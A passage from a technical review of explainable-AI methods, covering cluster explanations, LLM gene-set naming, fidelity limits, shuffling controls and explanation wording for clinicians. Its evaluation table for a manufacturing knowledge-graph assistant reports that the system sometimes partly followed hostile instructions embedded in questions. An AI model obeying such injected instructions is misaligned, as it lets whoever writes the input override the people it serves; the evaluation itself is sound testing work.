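R is the number of cases, C the size of the cluster, H the number of cases that fit the explanation, and B the number that fit it and are in the cluster. The first bracket gives more weight to explanations that cover more cases. The second is the explanation's precision minus the precision of a random guess.

In one test, an algorithm grouped 92 researchers by co-authorship. An expert explained one cluster of 22 by saying that they all worked on the Semantic Web. Dedalo first found the tag "Semantic Web", which scored 7.6%, and then a longer path, which scored 12.8%. The longer path covered people who had belonged to a project whose director also worked on a project called SmartProducts.

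A score is hard to judge without its maximum, which an explanation reaches if it covers every member of the cluster and no one else. For this cluster, the maximum is 22/92 × (1 − 22/92) ≈ 18.2%. A score of 12.8% therefore indicates a good but not perfect description. It would result, for example, if the path covered 18 of the 22 members and 8 of the 70 other researchers.

The results for library books were much weaker. In a collection of 6,969 books, one cluster consisted of 335 that music technology students had borrowed. The best explanation, that the books' topics came under physical science in the Library of Congress's subject headings, scored 0.5% out of a possible 4.6%. Tiddi and colleagues consider it better than "sound recording", which scored 0.2%, but a librarian would probably find the shorter explanation more useful.

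Dedalo also depends on links between datasets. When Tiddi and colleagues clustered students by home region, they found that some faculties attracted more students from certain regions. They suspected an economic or demographic reason, but the program could not reach the relevant data because no links connected that data to the students' records. The Open University has since taken the Dedalo demo offline.

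### Changing the clusters to fit the explanations

Dedalo does not change the clusters it explains, but *ExCut* (Gad-Elrab, Stepanova and colleagues, 2020) uses the explanations to improve them. It turns the items in a knowledge graph into embeddings, clusters them with k-means and searches for a rule that describes each cluster. It then adds to the graph the cluster memberships that the rules imply, adjusts the embeddings and clusters again.

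They illustrate the scoring with six people who have Covid-19, three in a cluster infected at work and three in a cluster infected while travelling. Coverage is the share of a cluster's members that fit a rule. Exclusive coverage is that share minus the average coverage of the other clusters, or zero if any other cluster fits the rule at least as well.

| Rule | Coverage, work cluster | Coverage, travel cluster | Best exclusive coverage |
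|---|---|---|---|
| Has Covid-19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Is male | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Works with an infected person | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Visited a risk area | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The largest test used 3,900 songs, books and films from the knowledge graph YAGO, with the labels "song", "book" and "film" removed. K-means alone put 52% of them in the right group, while the best versions of ExCut reached 97%. Average exclusive coverage rose from 0.42 to 0.93. The main rule was "created by a writer" for books and "created by an artist" for songs.

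However, clusters that are easier to explain can be less accurate. On a dataset of 1,293 terrorist attacks, one version of ExCut raised exclusive coverage from 0.17 to 0.80, but accuracy fell from 53% to 45%. Rules for the true groups reached an exclusive coverage of only 0.33, so the program had found groups that were easier to describe than the real ones. Changing the clusters this way may be fine for exploring a large collection, but not when an expert needs to understand existing clusters, such as the patient groups a hospital already uses.

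### Language models that name gene sets

A quicker way for a biologist to find out what a list of genes has in common is to ask a language model. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the genes of 1,000 GO terms and asked it to name each set without seeing the term. In 60% of cases, GPT-4's name was closer in meaning to the correct term than to at least 95% of all terms. In another 13%, the name matched a broader term. For example, GPT-4 gave the genes for "negative regulation of triglyceride catabolic process" the name "lipid metabolism and trafficking".

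Together these make up the reported 73% success rate. The rate may be lower for new clusters, because GO's terms and gene lists are public and GPT-4 may have seen them in training.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether models would invent a name for genes with nothing in common. GPT-4 correctly declined to name 87% of random gene sets. The other four models were often confident about random sets, and Llama 2 was not significantly less confident about them than about real ones. Standard enrichment analysis returned no term for 73% of random sets, which is surprisingly poor for a test with a corrected 5% significance threshold. The background gene list may not have suited the way the team drew the genes.

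On 300 clusters from real experiments, GPT-4 named fewer clusters than enrichment did, but its names fitted better.

| | GPT-4 | GO enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters named | 135 | 229 |
| Named clusters with at least 10% overlap | 42 | 33 |
| Named clusters with at least 20% overlap | 21 | 4 |

Overlap is again the number of shared items, here genes, divided by the number in at least one of the two sets. Even GPT-4's names usually had an overlap below 10%, so most of them left out many of the cluster's genes or applied to many genes outside it.

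GPT-4 also wrote a justification for each name. Reviewers checked 403 sentences and could verify 88% of them. A separate GPT-4 system added citations, but in 22% of cases the cited paper's title and abstract did not support the sentence.

Checking names against databases helps somewhat. In *GeneAgent*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 break its answer into claims, look up each claim in biological databases and revise the answer. Across 1,106 gene sets, 76.9% of the names were closer to the correct one than to 90% of the alternatives, compared with 74.5% for GPT-4 alone. Exact matches in meaning rose from 3 to 15. The program marked 84% of its claims as supported and 8% as refuted, and reviewers agreed with 92% of a sample of 132 decisions. It rejected some correct names because the databases did not cover them.

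The reported accuracy depends heavily on how researchers compare names. Ross, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *SoftGene*, measured how many words the generated names shared, in order, with GO's names. On a scale from 0 to 1, GeneAgent scored 0.116 and their own system 0.267. When they measured similarity in meaning, the scores were much closer, at 0.768 and 0.806. They had trained their system on other GO names, so part of its advantage probably comes from imitating GO's wording. *Gene-R1* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with large gains over GPT models in shared words but only 3% to 8% in meaning.

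Repeating the question is not a reliable check either. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), language models ranked genes almost identically on every run but could still disagree with a statistical analysis of the same data. Most of these tests used models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so current error rates may be lower.

It is safer to have a language model suggest a function and then test it statistically. *Enhancing gene set overrepresentation analysis with large language models* has a language model write candidate gene sets, then runs an ordinary enrichment test on them. *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses* tests the model's proposed functions directly and checks whether their significance changes appropriately as random genes dilute the list.

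A literature search alone is a weaker check. *Novel 4D Tensor Decomposition-Based Approach Integrating Tri-Omics Profiling Data* found too many enriched terms to interpret, used Gemini to produce a summary, and kept only what it could confirm in the literature. This can remove false statements about genes, but true statements about individual genes do not show that a function is unusually common in the cluster.

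### What members share and why they were grouped

Tiddi and colleagues write that the Semantic Web researchers "have been clustered together because" of the projects they had belonged to. But the algorithm used only co-authorship records. The shared projects may have led these people to write together, or they may just be something many of them have in common. Evidence that a cluster's members share a property is different from evidence that the property caused the grouping, so each claim needs its own test.

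To test a shared property, a developer can shuffle the cluster labels among the cases 1,000 times, keeping each cluster the same size, and repeat the whole search after each shuffle. The developer then compares the best score from the real clusters with the best score from each shuffle. If 200 shuffles do at least as well, the explanation is probably a coincidence. Repeating the full search each time accounts for the number of paths or terms the program tried. In the example with four patients, the heart-failure patients would make up cluster 2 in one of every six shuffles, so even a perfect match is weak evidence. The developer can also assign new cases to the clusters and check whether the description still holds.

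To test why the algorithm grouped the cases, the developer has to change what it received and run it again:

| Change to the patient example, with stay in hours | Resulting groups | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove age | A and C; B and D | Age was not needed |
| Remove length of stay | A and B; C and D | The grouping depended on stay |
| Measure stay in days | A and B; C and D | The grouping depended on the unit |

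The developer should also try other distance measures and numbers of clusters. If two patients stay together only when k is 2, the choice of k is part of the reason they are grouped. For the researchers, the developer can remove the papers from the shared projects, cluster again and see whether the group breaks up. For genes, the features are activity levels in different samples, so the biologist can leave out samples. A cluster that disappears without the samples processed on one particular day may reflect a fault in the laboratory, even if its genes share a GO term. The clustering algorithm, unlike a neural network wired by gene pathways, never received the GO term, so deleting the term would not change the cluster.

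For a single case, k-means allows an exact calculation. With stay in hours, the centre of cluster 1 is at age 55 and 60 hours, and the centre of cluster 2 is at age 59 and 276 hours. Patient D is 74 and stayed 264 hours:

- Squared distance to cluster 1: 19² + 204² = 41,977
- Squared distance to cluster 2: 15² + 12² = 369

Length of stay accounts for 41,472 of the difference of 41,608, or 99.7%, and age accounts for the rest. Heart failure contributes nothing directly, though it may be why the patient stayed so long. For example, a new patient aged 60 with heart failure who goes home after 48 hours is much closer to the centre of cluster 1, so k-means would put that patient with the pneumonia cases.

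## Checking whether the explanation describes the model

Liartis and colleagues argue in *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* that when explanations are rules over a knowledge graph, errors are likely to come from the data and the ontology rather than the explanation algorithm, and that these are usually easier to control. Someone still has to check both, and a high fidelity score does not rule out four problems, each of which needs its own test: the ontology may lack the concept that matters, a rule may fit by luck, two concepts may always occur together, and a random hierarchy may work as well as the real one.

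### Cases the ontology cannot tell apart

Suppose a classifier of cough recordings has processed 100 patients, and a doctor has recorded one finding for each.

| Recorded finding | Patients | Selected by the classifier | Best single answer | Patients it matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throat | 60 | 54 | Select | 54 |
| Dry cough | 40 | 10 | Do not select | 30 |

A rule can use only the recorded findings, so it must give one answer for all 60 patients with a sore throat and one answer for all the other 40. It can therefore match the model on at most 54 + 30 = 84 of the 100 patients, a fidelity of 84%, however long the rule is.

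The same reasoning gives a limit for any dataset. Sort the cases into groups with identical descriptions. If group g has n_g cases and the classifier selects p_g of them, then:

highest possible fidelity = (1/n) × Σ max(p_g, n_g − p_g), summed over all groups

Here n is the total number of cases. With more than two classes, the maximum becomes the number of cases in the group's most common class. The calculation needs no search, so a developer can do it before running any rule-finding software.

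A reasoner cannot raise the limit, because two patients with the same recorded findings also have the same implied findings. Using broader concepts can lower it. If a display replaced both "sore throat" and "dry cough" with "finding", all 100 patients would fall into one group, and the limit would drop to 64%. The rule "select everyone" also has a fidelity of 64%, so 64% is the right baseline for judging a score of 84%.

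The maximum possible agreement with the classifier can be even lower for the queries that Liartis and colleagues use, because those queries cannot express "no dry cough". Any query that covers a patient with only a sore throat also covers a patient with a sore throat and a dry cough. If the classifier selects the first patient and rejects the second, every such query misclassifies at least one of them, even though their descriptions differ.

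A developer can use the limit to decide whether to improve the search or add concepts to the ontology. If the best rule found so far has a fidelity of 80%, a better search could add at most 4 percentage points, and the remaining 16 require new concepts. A doctor could look for a missing concept by comparing the six rejected recordings from patients with sore throats with some of the 54 selected ones. If all six are noisy, the ontology probably needs a concept for background noise, just as the loan ontology needed one for credit history.

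However, a limit of 100% is not reassuring. If the descriptions are so detailed that no two patients share one, each patient forms a separate group, and the formula gives 100% even for a classifier that assigns labels at random.

### Rules that fit by chance

Detailed descriptions also give the software more chances to find a lucky match. Suppose it has 10 cases and 2,000 concepts, and assume for simplicity that the concepts are independent and that each covers any given case half the time. The chance that one concept matches the classifier's output on all 10 cases is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of the 2,000 does so is:

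1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^2,000 ≈ 0.86

The software would therefore find a perfect explanation of a coin toss 86% of the time. With 20 cases, the figure falls to 0.2%.

That counts only single concepts, and most programs also combine them. If the classifier selects 5 of the 10 cases, about 460 of the roughly 2 million pairs joined by "and" would match its output perfectly. If it selects 10 of 20 cases, the expected number is 0.1.

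The formula gives only a rough idea of the risk, because real concepts are not independent (every dry cough is a cough, for example) and most cover far fewer than half the cases. For a real ontology, a developer can estimate the risk by shuffling the classifier's outputs among the cases and repeating the whole search, as with cluster labels.

The simplest remedy is to set some cases aside before the search and test the chosen rule on them. A rule that matched by luck will agree with the classifier on only about half of these cases. The test works only if the developer chooses the rule before running it. Someone who tests 500 lucky rules on 10 held-out cases has a 39% chance of finding at least one that agrees with the classifier on all 10.

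Ten held-out cases are too few to show that a rule matches the classifier. A rule that agrees with the classifier on all 10 could still disagree with it on up to 26% of cases in general, at the 95% confidence level. Agreement on all of 100 cases lowers that limit to 3%.

### Testing labels for hidden neurons

Research on hidden neurons relies heavily on tests with new cases. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* describes one such test for a scene classifier whose studied layer has 64 neurons. Concept induction had produced the candidate label "crosswalk" for neuron 1.

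The team then downloaded 233 new pictures of crosswalks. Of the 186 they used first, 165 (89%) activated the neuron, above the 80% they required to confirm a label. They kept the other 47 for a statistical test of whether crosswalks activated the neuron more strongly than other pictures did, and the label passed that test too.

They also tried labels from GPT-4 and from CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text. Sen Sarma and colleagues later repeated the concept-induction test on a second classifier.

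| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label, out of 64 | Also passed the statistical test | Different labels among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction, first classifier | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4, first classifier | 27 | 25 | 12 |
| CLIP-Dissect, first classifier | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Concept induction, second classifier | 32 | 29 | 23 |

Even at best, half of the neurons have no confirmed label. Confirmation is a weak standard because it ignores how often a neuron responds to other things. In the second classifier, the "fence" neuron responded to 99% of fence images but also to 78% of other images, so its activation is hardly evidence of a fence. The most selective confirmed neuron, for crosswalks, responded to 81% of crosswalk images and 23% of other images. If 5% of images showed a crosswalk, only about 15% of the images that activated this neuron would show one.

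Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) measured these false responses in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*. Among images without a buffet, 12.4% activated the "buffet" neuron above a fifth of its maximum. The researchers conclude that a buffet detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases, but this confuses the share of buffet-free images that activate the neuron with the share of its responses that are wrong. If 5% of images showed a buffet and the neuron responded to every one, 70% of its responses would still be to images without a buffet. The rate of false responses was also higher on a second set of images, at 25.8%.

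A combination of neurons can distinguish a concept better than a single neuron. One "skyscraper" neuron responded to 99% of skyscraper images, but also to 70% of other images. Four neurons together responded to 81% of skyscraper images and 13% of other images.

A good label for a neuron does not show that the neuron affects the classifier's decision. To test that, a developer can set the neuron to zero and run the classifier again on pictures of crosswalks. The number of confirmed labels also does not indicate how much a classifier relies on irrelevant cues. Dalal and colleagues confirmed 40.5% of the links they tested between neurons and image properties for a sugarcane dataset with moderate background bias, and 19.2% for a cassava dataset with strong background bias.

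### Concepts that always occur together

New cases cannot help if two properties always occur together. For example, if everyone with a sore throat stopped coughing early, all their recordings would be short.

| | Short recording | Long recording |
|---|---|---|
| Sore throat | 50 patients, all selected | No patients |
| No sore throat | No patients | 50 patients, none selected |

"Sore throat" and "short recording" each have a fidelity of 100%. More patients from the same clinic would leave the same two cells empty, so both rules would pass any test on held-out cases. The developer can only tell the rules apart by filling an empty cell. This could mean finding patients with a sore throat and a long recording, or shortening the 50 long recordings and running the classifier again. If the classifier now selects 45 of them, length matters. If it selects none, a short recording alone is not enough.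 The developer should cut only silence, because cutting anything else might remove coughs.

This problem is common in practice. Dalal and colleagues cite a study in which neural networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital had produced a chest X-ray. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so information about the hospital leaked into the pneumonia predictions. In another study, a model given only eight background pixels from each plant photograph reached 49% accuracy, compared with 2.6% by chance. An ontology of lung findings or leaf diseases has no concept for either cue, so a search over it would return whichever medical or botanical concept fitted best.

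*OCCAM*, whose ontology-based reports scored well with human and AI judges, describes a way to run such experiments on images automatically:

1. A language model that accepts images lists the concepts in a picture, such as "beak" and "feathers".
2. A segmentation program finds the pixels that belong to each concept.
3. An image editor removes one concept and fills the gap to match its surroundings.
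4. The classifier processes the edited picture, and the drop in its confidence becomes the concept's score.

If removing the feathers lowered the classifier's confidence in "macaw" from 0.90 to 0.20, the feathers would score 0.70. The team ran the method on 15,380 images with a standard classifier, ResNet50. Removing a concept reduced the classifier's confidence by 47% on average, and removing the most influential concept in each image reduced it by 94%. For regions chosen by a competing method, the reductions were 44% and 84%.

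Removing a large object can easily cause a large drop. For macaws, the concepts with the biggest average effects included "parrot", "tropical bird" and "plumage", while the beak and eye had very little effect. But removing the parrot removes nearly everything that could identify a macaw, so the drop reveals little about what the classifier uses. In a later experiment, the team adjusted the scores for size. Removing one of the three most influential concepts cut the accuracy of one image-text model from 69% to 23%, and removing all three cut it to 7%. Erasing random patches of the same size would show how much of this loss comes from removing that much of the image, whatever it contains.

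The classifier might also react to the editing itself. The team compared the overall statistics of the edited and original images and found hardly any difference. That is reassuring about the collection as a whole, but individual images could still have flaws that affect the classifier. A more direct check is to erase and refill a patch of sky, because if the classifier's confidence drops, the editing caused the drop.

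The developer may also need to remove several concepts together, as with related diagnoses in Doctor XAI, because the classifier might recognise a macaw from either its beak or its feathers alone.

OCCAM builds its ontology from the results of these experiments rather than from an expert's concepts. The language model supplies the names, and the 30 people who rated the reports were online workers without domain expertise. Before a radiologist could use a similar system, a developer would have to link the names to medical terms and check that the editor can remove a lung finding convincingly.

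### Shuffling the ontology

Even when the concepts are right, the hierarchy above them may contribute nothing to the fit. A developer can test this by keeping the shape of the hierarchy, placing the concepts in it at random and repeating the search.

In the example of the five cough patients, the rule "a sore throat and a lung finding" matched the classifier because the ontology groups dry cough, loose cough and dyspnoea together and leaves out sore throat. There are 24 ways to arrange the four findings in the hierarchy's four places. In 6 of them, sore throat is outside the group and an equally exact rule exists, so a random hierarchy does as well as the medical one a quarter of the time.

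If the real ontology and a random grouping fit equally well, the fit gives no reason to think the classifier groups these findings as doctors do. The real ontology would still be useful, because a doctor can understand "lung finding" but not a random grouping.

This control matters most for neural networks whose wiring copies a biological hierarchy, as XAI-AGE's does, because researchers interpret their hidden nodes as biological processes. *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function* (2018) presents an early example, DCell, which predicts a cell's growth from its genes through 2,526 nodes, each named after a part or process of the cell. Of these, 484 account for 80% of the importance for growth. P-NET, a better-tested example, uses the mutations in a prostate tumour to predict whether the cancer has spread. It connects 9,229 genes to 3,073 pathways.

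The node names are trustworthy only if each node has learned to represent the process it is named after. A shuffled network still has a node called "DNA repair", but the node is connected to arbitrary genes. If the shuffled network predicts as well as the original, the original's accuracy is not evidence that its node names describe what the nodes represent.

Results of this test conflict:

- Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023), in *Reusability report*, shuffled P-NET's links without changing their number and trained 30 networks with each kind of wiring. The shuffled networks were significantly less accurate.
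- Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, did the same for 15 published designs, with 20 runs of each. Shuffling made no significant difference in 12 of them and improved the other 3.
- *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* reports that a network with true biological links performed 24% better on average than one with random links. The plausible range was 11% to 40%.

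Caranzano and colleagues think these designs help mainly because they have few links, which reduces overfitting when there are thousands of genes and few patients. The third study partly supports this view, since its network outperformed several standard designs even with random links. The designs, datasets and shuffling methods all differ, so a developer cannot assume a new network would behave like P-NET, and each new network needs its own control.

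A model that recovers well-known disease genes still needs that control. Caranzano and colleagues looked at the 100 most important features in one cancer model. With real pathways, 21 were already linked to tumours, and with shuffled pathways, 20 were. Both networks take genes as inputs, so either can learn which genes are useful without learning anything about pathways.

### Scores that change with retraining

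Shuffling tests the wiring but not the importance scores that biologists read. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) tested those scores in P-NET and DTox, a similar network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, but not in DCell.

When P-NET was retrained 50 times on the same data, with only the random starting weights changed, its accuracy and many scores stayed about the same, but other scores changed. In two of the layers, the node that ranked first in the published network typically came second. DTox was much less stable. The correlation between its scores from two training runs ranged from 0.98, almost the same pattern, to −0.98, almost the reverse.

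This happens because several genes can carry the same information, and the starting weights affect which of them a network learns to use. An explanation of one run may still be correct for that run. A hospital that uses one fixed network needs the explanation for that network, while a biologist looking for causes of cancer should average the explanations from many networks.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET on artificial data to see how much the wiring alone affects the scores.

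| Training data | What a fair score would show | What happened | Correlation with the real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gene predicts the outcome perfectly | No gene more useful than another | Some nodes consistently scored much higher | 0.25 |
| Outcomes shuffled among patients | No gene useful | Scores were about as large as the real ones | 0.48 |

Nodes that receive information from more of the network tend to score higher regardless of the data. To correct for this, Esser-Skala and Fortelny took the scores obtained with real data and subtracted those obtained with shuffled data. The androgen receptor gene, AR, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer, still had a high score after the correction, while the score for TP53, a gene with many functions, fell below zero.

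The correction seems to remove a real distortion. Uncorrected scores from P-NET models trained separately on four kinds of cancer were suspiciously similar, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.83. After correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. But a negative score for TP53 does not show that P-NET ignores the gene. Testing that would require replacing the TP53 data with typical values and checking whether the predictions change.

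Few developers had made such checks. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 similar models and found repeated training runs for one and a comparison with shuffled outcomes for another. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a later review, adds that when samples are small, interpretations can also change depending on which patients are used for training.

The group that developed P-NET has since tested it on data with known answers. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) randomly split data from real patients into two groups and changed how often one gene was mutated in one group. Whenever P-NET predicted the groups better than chance, it ranked the altered gene first. When the groups did not differ, all the scores were close to zero, but frequently mutated genes still ranked higher, so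 a ranking is worth reading only if the model predicts well.

These results are encouraging for gene scores but less informative about pathways, because the researchers planted the signals in genes. A low score is also poor evidence that a gene is unimportant in the disease. In a simulation with 10,000 samples, P-NET recovered 80% of the genes that mattered only in combination with others, but 60% when other genes had strong effects of their own. It could detect the combinations but relied on them less when an easier signal was available.

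Pathway databases may contain false links. In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) added 100 random links to a network that models signals inside cells to see whether training would weaken them. They repeated this 50 times for each dataset and setting. Training weakened the random links more than the database links, provided the penalty on large weights was strong enough. The team considers passing this test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a network. Random links are probably easier to reject than the plausible mistakes in a real database, and most such networks cannot add a link that the database lacks.

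### Which failures affect feature attribution

Attribution starts from the model's own inputs, which protects it from some of these problems but not all.

| Failure | Does feature attribution share it? |
|---|---|
| Missing concepts | No, because every input gets a share. The problem returns if a developer groups the inputs under concepts and hides the rest. |
| Chance fit | Mostly no, because the method calculates shares from the model and does not search for a matching description. The model itself may have learned a coincidence. |
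| Properties that occur together | Partly. If recording length is an input, changing it alone can reveal its effect. Versions that preserve correlations may give credit to an input the model ignores. |
| Wrong hierarchy | No for single inputs. Yes for Owen values and other scores that depend on groups. |
| Changes with retraining | Yes, because a retrained model may use different inputs. |

Esser-Skala and Fortelny note that nobody has described the wiring bias for methods that score inputs instead of hidden nodes. But *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* cites evidence that two such methods, LIME and SHAP, can give unstable results and that a biased classifier can fool them.

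For the cough classifier, a concept rule and an attribution that highlights moments in the recording can be checked against each other. If the rule is "dry cough" but the highlighted moments are all silence, at least one of the two explanations is misleading.

### A checklist

1. Calculate the highest possible fidelity before searching for rules. If it is too low for the expert's purpose, add concepts first.
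2. Report a rule's fidelity next to that of giving every case the most common answer.
3. Set aside at least 100 cases, choose one rule without looking at them, and test it once.
4. Shuffle the model's outputs, repeat the whole search, and count how often it finds an equally good rule.
5. Ask the people who collected the data what else differs between the selected and rejected cases, including the site, the equipment and the length of recordings.
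6. Change the suspected cause in the model's input and run the model again. Include one edit that should make no difference.
7. Shuffle the hierarchy and repeat the search or the training.
8. If the explanation is meant to reveal something about the field and not just one model, retrain the model and see whether the explanation survives.
9. If nobody can change the input in the relevant way, present the rule as a summary of the model's outputs and not as the reason for them.

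## Wording the explanation and testing it with experts

Experts ask different questions about the same prediction, and one set of numbers is not enough to answer them all. The hospital model predicts a stay of 142 hours for the patient with heart failure, atrial fibrillation and pneumonia, 46 hours more than for the reference patient. Shapley values are a good answer if the doctor asks why, and they attribute 14 of the 46 hours to pneumonia. But if the doctor asks what the model would predict without the pneumonia, the answer is 120 hours. The prediction falls by 22 hours because it also loses the 12 hours that the model adds only when all three conditions are present. A doctor who subtracted pneumonia's Shapley value from the prediction would wrongly expect 128 hours.

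### Matching the answer to the question

*Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2023), from the group behind the kidney-disease dashboard, addresses this problem by describing 15 types of explanation. For each type, it gives example questions and the material a system needs to answer them. The table shows six of the types applied to the hospital model.

| The doctor's question | Type of explanation | What the system needs |
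|---|---|---|
| Why 142 hours? | Rationale | Feature attributions for this patient, or a record of the system's steps |
| Why 142 hours and not 96? | Contrastive | The facts behind this prediction, and the facts that would have led to the other |
| What if there were no pneumonia? | Counterfactual | A second prediction, from the changed record |
| Which earlier patients were like this one? | Case-based | Similar past cases |
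| What research supports this? | Scientific | Published evidence |
| How reliable is the model? | Safety and performance | The system's design plans, and its training and test data |

The ontology expresses these requirements in OWL, so a reasoner can apply them. A developer enters the prediction, the method, the question and whatever the explanation draws on, and the reasoner infers which types the explanation belongs to. In one worked example, on credit approval, the data scientist gets general rules for approval, the loan officer gets examples of typical customers, and the applicant gets the factors that would change the decision.

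An explanation with the right components meets the requirements even if those components don't describe the model. In a food example, the question "Why should I eat spiced cauliflower soup?" is answered by saying that cauliflower is in season. The reasoner classes this as a contextual explanation because the season is part of the food's surroundings. The ontology's definition requires a contextual explanation to refer to things that affected the computation, but the reasoner would class the answer the same way even if the recommender had ignored the season.

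The ontology provides the weakest support for the question about reliability. A doctor would want to know the model's typical error for patients like this one, but the team was still investigating how to represent error measures. The ontology is intended for system designers, and two designers from the team's own lab, but no domain experts, reviewed the questions it can answer.

*MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses the ontology to answer typed questions about a diabetes model. A language model turns the question into a logical form and picks a type of explanation. The software looks up which methods can produce that type and runs them. A language model then writes up the output.

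Each step introduced errors. The logical forms had an F1 score of 59%. The rules the system extracted to explain the diabetes model had an average fidelity of only 0.31. The final text scored 25% for faithfulness, a measure of how closely it kept to the material it was meant to summarise. The team ran these experiments in spring 2024. Newer language models would probably do better at reading questions and writing answers, but they would not improve the rules, which come from a separate method.

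One example question was about a 55-year-old man with a body mass index (BMI) of 18. The system found no matching patients, which is unsurprising because the dataset contains only women. It also returned two rules: a BMI of 32.25 or less means no diabetes, and a BMI above 37.05 means diabetes. The text called them "a clear guideline", although their fidelity was 0.4 and they don't cover a BMI of 35.

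Twenty students and researchers who work with AI then rated the system. The paper reports that more than 90% responded positively about trust. But the only item above 90% in its ratings table is "I want to know more about what the AI did", which could just as well mean that the explanations left people unsatisfied. Only 33% were confident in the system, even though the table counts neutral answers as positive.

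### Letting a language model search a knowledge graph

Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, of manufacturing models, stored the explanations in a graph before anyone asked a question. In their factory setting, a robot arm places screws into holes at different angles, and models predict from the screw's shape and the arm's attributes whether a placement will succeed. The graph extends ML-Schema. It contains the tasks, datasets, models and hardware, along with explanations such as Shapley values. To answer a question, the system works in four steps:

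1. The language model receives a list of the graph's classes and picks the relevant ones.
2. It picks the particular nodes to start from.
3. The software sends it the contents of those nodes, and the language model asks for more until it replies with a stop word or a request returns nothing new.
4. It writes an answer from the collected facts.

For example, someone might ask which tasks a dataset from September 2024 influences. The search starts at the class "Dataset", moves to that particular dataset, and follows the links to the task of placing screws. Bayer and colleagues chose this search over having the language model write database queries, which they considered a further source of errors.

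The evaluation had two parts. In the first, 20 people with professional experience in AI rated eight answers from the point of view of a developer and eight from that of a factory worker. They scored helpfulness and understandability, structure and length from 1 to 5. In the second, the team tried 24 harder questions. (The abstract gives the total as 33, which does not quite match these numbers.)

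Average ratings were in the middle to upper part of the scale, and were slightly higher and more consistent in the developer role. In the worker role, ratings for length fell as the questions became more complex, and unexplained technical terms in the answers confused some participants. Participants wanted a short summary first, with details available afterwards.

These ratings are a poor guide to how workers would respond, because AI professionals were guessing what a worker would find clear. The ratings also don't measure errors, because the team had checked beforehand that every answer was correct so that participants would judge only the presentation.

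The harder questions exposed more problems:

| Kind of question | What the system did |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Usually assumed a meaning without asking |
| Built on a false premise | Mostly corrected it, using the graph |
| Outside the subject | Refused if clearly unrelated, but sometimes answered broad requests anyway |
| Absolute or biased wording | Challenged it only sometimes |
| Combining tasks, models and datasets | Answered consistently if the graph had the details |
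| Containing hostile instructions | Sometimes partly followed them |

It also often gave guidance on actions that it could not carry out.

One of the ambiguous questions was "What task is easier?" The system answered that picking up screws is easier than placing them. It gave two reasons: the description of screw-picking does not mention complications such as angles, and the graph links four kinds of model to screw placement but none to screw-picking.

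Both reasons rely on missing information. The graph might have no models for screw-picking because the task is too easy to need one, but also because nobody has tried to build one, every attempt failed, or nobody recorded the models that exist. In OWL, a missing link means "unknown", but the language model used it as evidence. If a developer added four models of screw-picking to the graph, the reason based on missing models would disappear, even though picking up a screw would be no harder.

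The conclusion may still be right, and the team describes the assumption as reasonable in its notes. But a worker couldn't tell that the answer depended on how complete the graph was. A better answer would include the fact that the graph doesn't record how difficult either task is, and a question about whether "easier" means easier for the robot or easier to predict. The developer can also record "no model trained" as an explicit fact, so the system can distinguish it from a gap in the records.

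The system used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. A newer model might output a question about what "easier" means, but it still could not determine why the link was missing.

Several systems from mid-2026 put the attributions directly into the language model's prompt. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) does this for energy systems, using a ranked list of features from SHAP and LIME. *Human Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation* (2026) describes a similar approach for network engineers, who supervise predictions of signal quality but are not usually AI specialists.

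*Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (2026) adds interaction values, which show how much of a prediction depends on features acting together. It notes that an earlier system, which gave ChatGPT 3.5 only the separate SHAP values, produced correct explanations 65% of the time. In the hospital example, even a perfect language model cannot work out from the values 24, 8 and 14 that the prediction without pneumonia is 120 hours. It needs the interaction values or, more simply, a way to run the hospital model again.

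The wording for the doctor could then be: "The model predicts 142 hours, 46 more than for a patient with the same record but none of these three conditions. Pneumonia accounts for 14 of the 46. Without pneumonia, the model would predict 120 hours." Each number comes from the model, and the text describes the comparison patient. In the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, several cardiovascular staff did not at first understand the units on a SHAP chart, and some asked for the normal range of each measurement. An ontology can supply both.

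### Comparing SHAP with a clinical explanation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) used an experiment with 63 clinicians to test how much such wording matters. The clinicians saw an AI system's advice in three formats: the result alone, the result with SHAP values, and the result with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. They made decisions about written patient cases before and after seeing the advice, and the researchers varied the order of the formats. The main measure, also used in the Doctor XAI study, was the weight of advice, where 0 means ignoring the suggestion and 1 means adopting it completely.

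| Average score | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
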